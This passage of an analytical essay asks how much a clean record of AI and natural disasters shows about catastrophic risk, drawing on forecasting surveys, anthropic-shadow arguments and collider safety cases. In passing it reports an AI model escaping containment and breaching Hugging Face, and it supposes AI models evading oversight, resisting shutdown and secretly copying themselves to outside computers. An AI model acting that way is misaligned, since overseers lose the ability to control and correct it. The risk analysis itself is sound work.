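Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six. That range is too wide to settle the dispute, but it counts against claims, based on history, that the risk is practically zero or that extinction is more likely than not.

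Steinhardt used a broader class of events, those that killed a large share of humanity. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as common. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics, and no new technology caused one directly. Steinhardt therefore argues that being a new technology is not enough to put AI far above the base rate. AI is worrying because of the features it shares with the things that did cause catastrophes. Like a new pathogen, it can copy itself and adapt quickly, and like an army, it may be able to coordinate and seek power.

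### When a clean record is no evidence at all

Any reference class of past AI systems has the further problem that AI may be dangerous only above some level of capability, such as the ability to run a long operation without human help and to resist being shut down. Systems below that level could not cause a catastrophe, so their record would be clean whether or not more capable systems are dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the record should not change anyone's belief in the danger.

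The first nuclear reactor had a threshold of this kind. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. A pile that is too small cannot sustain a chain reaction, because too many neutrons escape. Someone who only counted layers would have seen dozens added without a self-sustaining reaction and might have concluded that the next one was almost certainly safe too. The 57th layer made the pile large enough to sustain a chain reaction.

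In practice, nobody knows where the threshold for AI lies, or whether today's systems have already passed it. A clean record is then weak evidence. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI becomes dangerous above some threshold. If it does, they think there is a one in four chance that systems passed the threshold two years ago, and that the risk since then has been 20% a year. The chance of two clean years if AI is dangerous is then

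0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.91.

The probability that AI is dangerous at some level falls only from 10% to 9.2%. The probability that it is already dangerous falls proportionally much more, from 2.5% to 1.6%, while the probability that it will become dangerous only later rises very slightly. So a clean record can be a fairly good reason to feel safer about current systems, but it is a very poor reason to feel safer about their successors.

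The threshold argument can also become an excuse if people who fear AI raise the threshold each time a new model turns out to be harmless, because then no record could count against their view. To avoid this, they need to say in advance which capability they consider dangerous, how to measure it, and how long a system could have it without incident before they would change their minds.

### Would smaller failures come first?

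The main reply to the threshold argument is that AI improves gradually, so its failures should also grow gradually. On this view, an AI that could kill millions would come after AIs that could kill dozens and then thousands, and some of those earlier AIs would have failed. The absence of medium-sized disasters would then be evidence that a very large one is not coming. The economist Tim Harford makes the related point in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that smaller losses are observable and might be evidence about larger risks.

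How much the absence of smaller failures should lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe depends on how likely those failures would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it were not. Suppose there would be an 80% chance that an AI accident would already have killed 1,000 people if AI were heading for a catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it were not. The absence of such an accident would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9 and would lower a 10% probability of catastrophe to 2.4%. If the two chances were 15% and 10%, the probability would fall only to 9.5%.

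By the same reasoning, sceptics must take smaller failures seriously when they happen. With the first pair of numbers, one accident that killed 1,000 people should raise the belief from 10% to 47%. Sceptics therefore also need to say in advance what would count as a warning. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of containment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it was a loss of control, which is what the people giving the warnings fear.

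Evidence that capabilities grow smoothly would not be enough to support the reply, because harm could still increase suddenly. Fermi's pile grew smoothly too, but his team could predict roughly when the reaction would sustain itself only because they measured the neutrons as the pile grew. The equivalent for AI would be a measurable warning sign that rises steadily with capability and has the same cause as the catastrophe. Chatbots' medical mistakes would not qualify, since a model could stop making them and still be able to seize control of a power grid. Attempts to evade oversight might qualify, unless more capable models became better at hiding them.

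It would also help if the sizes of AI incidents followed a regular pattern, as those of asteroid impacts do, because we could then estimate how often large incidents happen from how often small ones do. Freitas-Groff tried to fit such a pattern to AI incidents and called the fit "tenuous and poor." Finally, people would need enough time to respond between a small failure and a large one. African mammals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to humans, while new AI models arrive every few months.

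Experts do expect smaller failures to be much more common than catastrophes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the May and June 2026 results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Some participants thought such events would lead governments to impose protections before anything worse happened. But these are forecasts, and the reply depends on a pattern that has actually been observed.

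### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

With so little evidence in the record, perhaps nobody should offer a probability. After Hubinger put the risk of extinction at more than 10% within a decade, Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the scientific-sounding number lent authority to an otherwise wild claim. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a fuller case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgement, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

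Induction requires a reference class. Car insurers have a good one in past drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of drivers might change an estimate by 20%. A reference class is harder to find for geopolitical events, but forecasters can still compare them with earlier negotiations or wars. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

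Deduction needs a theory that people can trust. Astronomers have one for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a giant asteroid hits the Earth, although nobody has seen it happen. They can then use physics to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

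That leaves judgement, which varies enormously. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reports that when a survey asked AI experts for the chance of human extinction within five years, their answers ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 10. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers."

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions also fails to show that a forecaster can be trusted on very small risks, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimating them. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it accurately while the other never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better. They conclude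 that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable."

That conclusion is too strong, because the problem is much easier to find by checking only the low forecasts than by looking at total scores. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the rule of three suggests that the forecasts were too high. This check can't show whether a person who is accurate about small risks in politics or medicine is also accurate about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes therefore still holds, though their objection about scoring is weaker than they claim.

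They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but leave these aside because, in their view, people who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof.

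Forecasters have a good answer to part of this, which is that refusing to give a number does not avoid making an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event without a number. Words are also harder to compare than numbers, because people mean very different things by "unlikely" or "negligible."

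People can also use numbers to show what would change their minds. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance and thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will soon help attackers shut down the US power grid for a day. Because they expect the attack, it might raise their estimate only to 10.2%. To be consistent, they would then have to lower it to 9.2% if the attack did not happen. A sceptic who started at one in a million and thought the attack very unlikely might multiply their estimate by 10 if it happened. Both can write down these changes beforehand, so others can check whether they keep to them.

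Forecasters add that a crowd's estimate can be informative even when the situation is new. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still ruling an invasion out. But Russia invaded within two weeks, so the forecast was soon tested, and forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from. A forecast of extinction from AI can't be checked so quickly, and there are no earlier cases to learn from. The Ukraine example shows that probabilities can make a disagreement clearer, but not that any particular figure for extinction is reliable.

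Narayanan and Kapoor object to some forecasting about AI, but they think forecasts of test scores or economic effects are useful because people can check them and learn which forecasters to trust.

### What forecasters have got right and wrong

From June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to forecast existential risk, in which 169 experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Institute's summary, reports that few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

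Such figures can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that, in a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds ("one in how many?") instead of percentages lowered estimates of the probability of extinction by six orders of magnitude. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible.

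More recent estimates concern a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a set of forecasts that the Institute collects from four leading AI models, and compared them with those of the LEAP experts:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
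| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts put the probability of a catastrophe of that size, from any cause, at 4.2% by 2050. That is close to the 4.7% that follows from Steinhardt's historical rate of 0.2% a year, although the experts attributed a large part of the risk to a technology that has never caused such an event.

A looser definition of "catastrophe" produces much higher probability estimates. The University of Queensland (2026) reported a survey in which experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted. Financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough to meet the survey's definition of a catastrophe.

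Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers. The Institute analyses them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by then and experts 8.6%. But participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

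Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen. The rare-failure argument works the same way. Predicting no catastrophe will be right in most years even if the danger is real, so being right in most years is weak evidence for the argument.

Later forecasts of AI progress were also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize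 problem, was about 2054. The LEAP experts surveyed by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

The evidence so far doesn't support the conclusion that people who were right about progress are also right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their beliefs about existential risk. Todd's comparison covers capabilities, revenue and the economy, but not disasters. On the economy, the cautious forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment. The same doubt applies to AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*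 (Alexander, 2026) says that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of questions.

The LEAP experts' median estimate of catastrophe for 2050 is five times as high if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. Someone who shared those conditional estimates but had expected slow progress should now give a higher figure because of the record on progress, even though no catastrophe has happened.

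## Asking whether a catastrophe would have shown in the record

A clean record is reassuring only if a real danger would probably have shown up in it. The danger might not have shown up if the record is too short to include a rare event, if most of the harm comes from a few enormous events that have not happened yet, or if nobody would have survived to record the event.

### Rare events are easy to miss

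An event with a 1% chance in each trial has a 60.5% chance (0.99^50) of not happening in 50 trials, so most people who watched 50 trials would never see it. They could use the rule of three to work out that the chance could still be as high as 6%, but few people do that calculation before making a decision.

In a 2004 study, *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 students gambles for small sums of money. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Half the students read the odds. The others had a button for each option and could press both as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one for real. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes.

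The main reason was that the students did not press the buttons for long. Across the six gambles in the study, the median number of presses was 15, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the gamble with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw too few losses took the gamble, but only six of the other 13 did. Recent presses also predicted the students' choices better than earlier ones did, and a rare event is seldom among the most recent presses.

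Parents can read that a common childhood vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a case. Hertwig and colleagues suggest this difference may be one reason why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines.

People may weigh what they see correctly but see too few rare events. Fox and Hadar raised this objection in 2006, and Barron and Ursino tested it in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). The largest body of evidence comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), in which Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience.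 In 36% of the trials where people decided when to stop sampling, at least one possible outcome never appeared.

But a difference remained even when people had seen each outcome about as often as its true probability implied, so small samples are probably not the only cause. Evidence that people give recent outcomes extra weight was mixed. The difference was about 20 percentage points when one option was safe and the other risky, but it nearly disappeared on one of the two measures when both were risky.

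These experiments had small stakes, but they suggest that both sides of the dispute over AI may misjudge the risk of a rare disaster. Someone who has used chatbots every day for years without harm has learned from experience, and may give such a disaster too little weight. People who learn from descriptions tend to give rare events too much weight, and this could affect someone who has mostly read about disasters. The two could disagree even if they had equally good information.

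Combining many small samples makes rare events easier to detect. A side effect that most doctors never see would appear about 70 times in a million vaccinations. Combining samples works well when each event does a similar amount of harm, as seizures do, but much less well when a single event can do more harm than all the others together.

### When a few events do most of the harm

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if a few very large events make up much of the total. The usual model is a power law, in which the chance that an event kills at least *x* people is

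(*x*₀/*x*)^α,

where *x*₀ is the smallest death toll that counts and α determines how quickly larger events become rarer. If α is 1, events at least ten times as large are a tenth as common. If α is 2, they are a hundredth as common.

The table describes an imaginary kind of disaster with an α of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, it comes in only six sizes.

| Deaths | Chance that a disaster is this size | Contribution to the average |
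|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 900 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 1 million | 0.09% | 900 |
| 10 million | 0.009% | 900 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 |

The true average is 5,500 deaths per disaster. Suppose a historian has a record of 50 disasters. Each had a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people or more, so there is a 60.5% chance that none of them did. A typical record without a disaster that large has 45 disasters with 1,000 deaths and five with 10,000, which gives an average of 1,900, or about a third of the true figure. Across all possible records, the historian's average is too low about 89% of the time. In the other cases it is too high, sometimes enormously, because the record happens to include one of the very largest disasters.

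If α were 2, the true average would be 1,100, and the most likely record of 50 disasters would average 1,000. So a short record is badly misleading only if the tail is heavy enough. But the best evidence of how heavy it is comes from the largest events, and there are very few of those.

Wars and epidemics seem to have heavy tails. Steinhardt's rates for historical catastrophes correspond to an α of about 1, although they come from only 11 events. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found heavy tails in 2,000 years of wars and 2,500 years of epidemics. They estimated that the true average death toll of a war is considerably higher than the recorded average.

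In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset applied similar reasoning to the decades since 1945, which have had relatively few large wars between states. Some scholars believe that war has become less likely. Clauset found that such a quiet period would not be unusual even if the risk of war had not changed, and that it would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to be statistically convincing evidence of a decline. The risk may still have fallen, but the quiet decades alone are not enough to show it.

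Not everyone accepts that the tails are this heavy. Álvaro Corral reanalysed the data on epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2021) and found that a power law fitted, but distributions with thinner tails fitted about equally well. If one of those is correct, gigantic epidemics are rarer than a power law implies. In any case, a power law for deaths cannot hold indefinitely, because an event cannot kill more people than are alive.

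For AI, the uncertainty is even greater, because Freitas-Groff's attempt to fit a pattern to AI incidents worked poorly. A low average harm per incident is therefore not good evidence that the worst incidents will be mild. But people who fear AI can't assume a heavy tail without a reason to think that harm could multiply, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

### The anthropic shadow

Some events could not be in any record because they would have killed everyone who might have kept one. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this selection effect makes people systematically underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes. They call the unobservable part of history the *anthropic shadow*.

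Their main example is a volcanic eruption as large as Toba's in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving it.

It is easiest to follow the argument by imagining 1,000 planets like Earth. Eruptions happen on 500 of them, and intelligent life survives on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with someone to study the past, and only 50 of them, or one in 11, have an eruption in their record. The true rate is 5.5 times as high. More generally, if the chance of the event is *P* and the chance of surviving it is *Q*, the share of survivors who find the event in their past is

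*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*).

This share approaches zero as *Q* does, however common the event is. For events that would certainly end humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates." Ćirković had explained the intuition earlier in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). A huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but nobody could find traces of one that happened yesterday, because nobody would be here to look.

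Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already tried to avoid the problem by using evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival. They wanted to know how often natural events permanently sterilise a planet. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but they argued that this alone could not rule out such events happening every 10,000 years on average, because Earth could have been extremely lucky.

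Researchers can check for many kinds of disaster by looking at other planets. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and in most scenarios people would still have been here to notice if one had. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, is harder to check for. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see that it had happened elsewhere until it arrived.

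For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were frequent, most civilisations would be on planets that formed early, because later ones would usually be destroyed before anyone evolved. If such events are τ years apart on average, a region of space has a probability of e^(−*t*/τ) of surviving for *t* years. If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed five billion years after the Big Bang would be about 55 times as likely to produce observers as one that formed four billion years later.

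If planet-destroying catastrophes were frequent, Earth's late formation would be a remarkable coincidence. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out an average time between such catastrophes (τ) below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Their upper bound is therefore about one catastrophe per billion years. They note that this bound does not generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible.

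### Why survival is still evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias does not exist. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, where supervolcanoes may kill everyone, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no such danger. Both use Earth's history to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt. Only Jill could have found that everyone on Earth had died, but she can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas concludes that Jack should reach the same estimate, since he knows all the same facts about Earth.

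On this view, the factor of 5.5 correctly describes how far the record would understate a true rate of one in two if life had somehow survived. We should then expect to find eruptions in only one period in 11. That doesn't mean someone who finds eruptions in one period in 11 should infer a rate of one in two, because life would probably not have lasted at that rate. The chance of surviving 22 periods would be 0.55^22, or about two in a million, compared with about 15% at a true rate of one in 11. Thomas describes the mistake as a form of base-rate neglect because it ignores what survival implies about the rate.

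The calculation can also be done in one step. Suppose there were eruptions in two of the 22 periods and life survived both. The probability of this record is proportional to

*P*² × (1 − *P*)^20 × *Q*².

The last part, *Q*², is the chance of surviving both eruptions. It is the same for every value of *P*, so it doesn't affect the comparison between rates. The rest of the formula makes the record about 5,000 times as probable at a rate of one in 11 as at a rate of one in two. The observed frequency is therefore a good estimate of the rate if the record is long enough.

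Thomas accepts that survivorship bias is real in other cases. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher chose them for their age. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be very good evidence. Nobody chose Earth from a list of surviving planets for Jack to study, so his situation need not be like that of the researcher who sought out centenarians.

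Thomas's argument makes the controversial assumption that we should match our beliefs to known chances in the usual way, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence reject this. But defending the anthropic shadow on those grounds has difficulties too. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the original argument works only with two assumptions that Ćirković and colleagues did not state. There must be a very large number of planets with observers, and people must make a very specific choice about which observers to compare themselves with. The second assumption is very problematic, according to the essay, because Bostrom himself had argued that such conclusions deserve respect only if they hold for a range of choices.

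Thomas's argument seems stronger, at least for the simple model. If it is right, Tegmark and Bostrom's bound still holds, but their elaborate method was unnecessary. A direct calculation from the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay gives a minimum τ of about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, which is more reassuring than their 2.5 billion.

Thomas's argument also weakens the objection that a record of failed prophecies could never include a correct prediction of extinction. Even if the record couldn't include one, humanity's survival is still evidence.

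### What 200,000 years of survival can show

If survival is evidence, our species has a long record to draw on. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They took 200,000 years as a cautious age for *Homo sapiens* and obtained these bounds:

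- At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.
- At one in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too.
- If the record includes the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, the second bound falls to one in 870,000.

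The rule of three gives a similar answer. With 200,000 clean years, the 95% upper bound is about one in 67,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether observation selection could bias the result. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, any species able to ask the question must have a long record. They found that if developing science depended on a single lucky step, this effect raised the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow the step was. With a high extinction rate, the few species that survived to develop science would usually have done so unusually early, so their records would be short.

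The result failed only when early success was almost impossible, as it would be if science always took nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this implausible because chance plays a part in almost all biological and cultural change. Thomas argues that the bounds hold even then, since surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The bounds also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, which do not depend on human survival.

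Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is not evidence that new technology is safe, because nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI did not exist for almost all of that time. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 81 years. That record alone would give an upper bound of about 3.6% on the annual risk of extinction from them, more than 2,000 times the bound for natural causes. The record for highly capable AI is a few years long at most, and it has not begun if the dangerous systems do not exist yet. Even some natural risks may have changed, since modern travel can spread a new disease much further than before.

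The natural record gives an upper bound of one in 87,000 a year on the risk from all natural hazards combined, or about 0.1% a century. This is close to the median sceptic's 0.12% for AI in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, so even the sceptics thought AI might be about as dangerous as the upper bound for all natural hazards.

### Looking for the smaller events

A record may lack a catastrophe for several reasons, so it helps to ask which smaller events should have been visible if the risk were real, and whether anyone was looking for them.

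The record is good evidence about the risk from asteroids because the process that sends huge asteroids towards Earth also sends many smaller ones, which leave craters. Erosion removes old craters on Earth but far fewer on the Moon. However, Ćirković and colleagues point out that lunar craters are hard to date and that most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. They say that searching for the asteroids themselves is now more important than counting craters. A large population of dangerous asteroids would be difficult to miss. The record is poor evidence about vacuum decay, which has no smaller version, so Tegmark and Bostrom had to use the ages of planets instead.

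AI is somewhere in between. People would notice an accident that killed 1,000 people, though they might not realise that AI had caused it. They could easily miss an AI model that secretly copied itself to an outside computer and then did nothing else.

A clean record is weaker evidence against a catastrophe when people are less likely to notice a failure. Suppose there would be an 80% chance of at least one such secret copy by now if AI were heading for a catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it were not. Someone who starts with a 10% belief in the catastrophe then learns that nobody has reported a copy. Their belief should fall to 2.4% if people would certainly have noticed one, to 6.6% if the chance of noticing was 50%, and only to 9.4% if it was 10%. Better monitoring could therefore make the same number of clean years much stronger evidence.

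## Allowing for errors in a very low estimate

Records seldom contain enough trials to show that a risk is as low as one in a billion, so people usually calculate such a figure from a theory, a model and some measurements, any of which may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much the chance of such an error should change the estimate.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, this is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and write P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then

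P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The report estimates only P(X|A), the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is still about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, or about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

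The correction matters only for very low estimates. Adding one in 100,000 to a risk of 10% makes it 10.001%, which wouldn't change anyone's decision, but adding it to a risk of 0.001% doubles the risk. The correction also applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, because P(X|A) is then zero but the rest of the formula is not.

### How arguments go wrong

Error rates in science and medicine are only a rough guide to whether a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also estimate that hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong 1–2% of the time, even though such mistakes can kill. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the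 statistical results, but most came from rounding or copying. The formula depends on the rate of errors large enough to undermine the conclusion, which is lower.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- **Model.** The general theory is right, but the people applying it to the case leave out something important.
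- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm.

An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all free of serious flaws. If the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 1.2%.

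Their main example of a model error is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. The designers at Los Alamos, leading experts who knew that the stakes were high, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the relevant nuclear physics, but their model neglected the reactions of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

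### Gold nuclei and strange matter

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collider would destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, setting off vacuum decay, or making a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many particles called strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might convert the atoms around it into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet.

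The main empirical reply was the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another and with planets and stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions were dangerous, we should see the damage. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues applied this argument to vacuum decay in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, citing an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions had already occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so they put the upper bound on the risk at about 2 in 10^36.

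Strangelets were harder to rule out because any made in a collider could be much slower than any made by cosmic rays. In RHIC, two beams collide head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. One made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would keep moving at nearly the speed of light, and would probably break up before it could do any harm. The Moon's survival might therefore show only that fast strangelets are harmless.

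Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Such collisions are rare, but some would produce slow strangelets, which would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars. A star that turned into strange matter would release at least as much energy as a supernova, and astronomers know roughly how often supernovae occur. Dar and colleagues used that rate to calculate that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below one in 10^19 per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, the upper bound for RHIC was 2 in 10^9 a year.

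They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years." Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this was wrong, because a bound of 2 in 10^9 a year adds up to one over 500 million years and so does not rule out near-certain destruction. He also criticised the first version of the Brookhaven review for finding "a comfortable margin of error" in a bound of about one in 10,000, a phrase the reviewers dropped from their next version. Kent stressed that all these figures were upper bounds and that the true risk might well be zero.

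The calculation by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the bound itself. Jaffe and colleagues had already described one way the calculation could fail. If strangelets lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but then decayed, those made in space would vanish before reaching a star, while one made at RHIC might still have time to do damage. Jaffe and colleagues did not think this likely, and relied mainly on theory anyway. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, even in tiny lumps, and negatively charged, and a collision as hot as RHIC's would have to be able to make it. They had reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

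RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom objected that its safety case had ignored observation selection. Their corrected bound on the risk from accelerators was one in 10^12 a year. Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, the correction was mistaken. Either way, experts had published an error in assessing a catastrophic risk. But the new bound was lower than the one Dar and colleagues had calculated, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not always mean that the danger is greater.

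### Three arguments about black holes

The question came up again with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the physics laboratory CERN started near Geneva in 2008. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Only two years later, according to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions too small to notice.

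The cosmic-ray argument still offered some reassurance. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, while a slow one from the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with three arguments, each of which assumes that the ones before it have failed:

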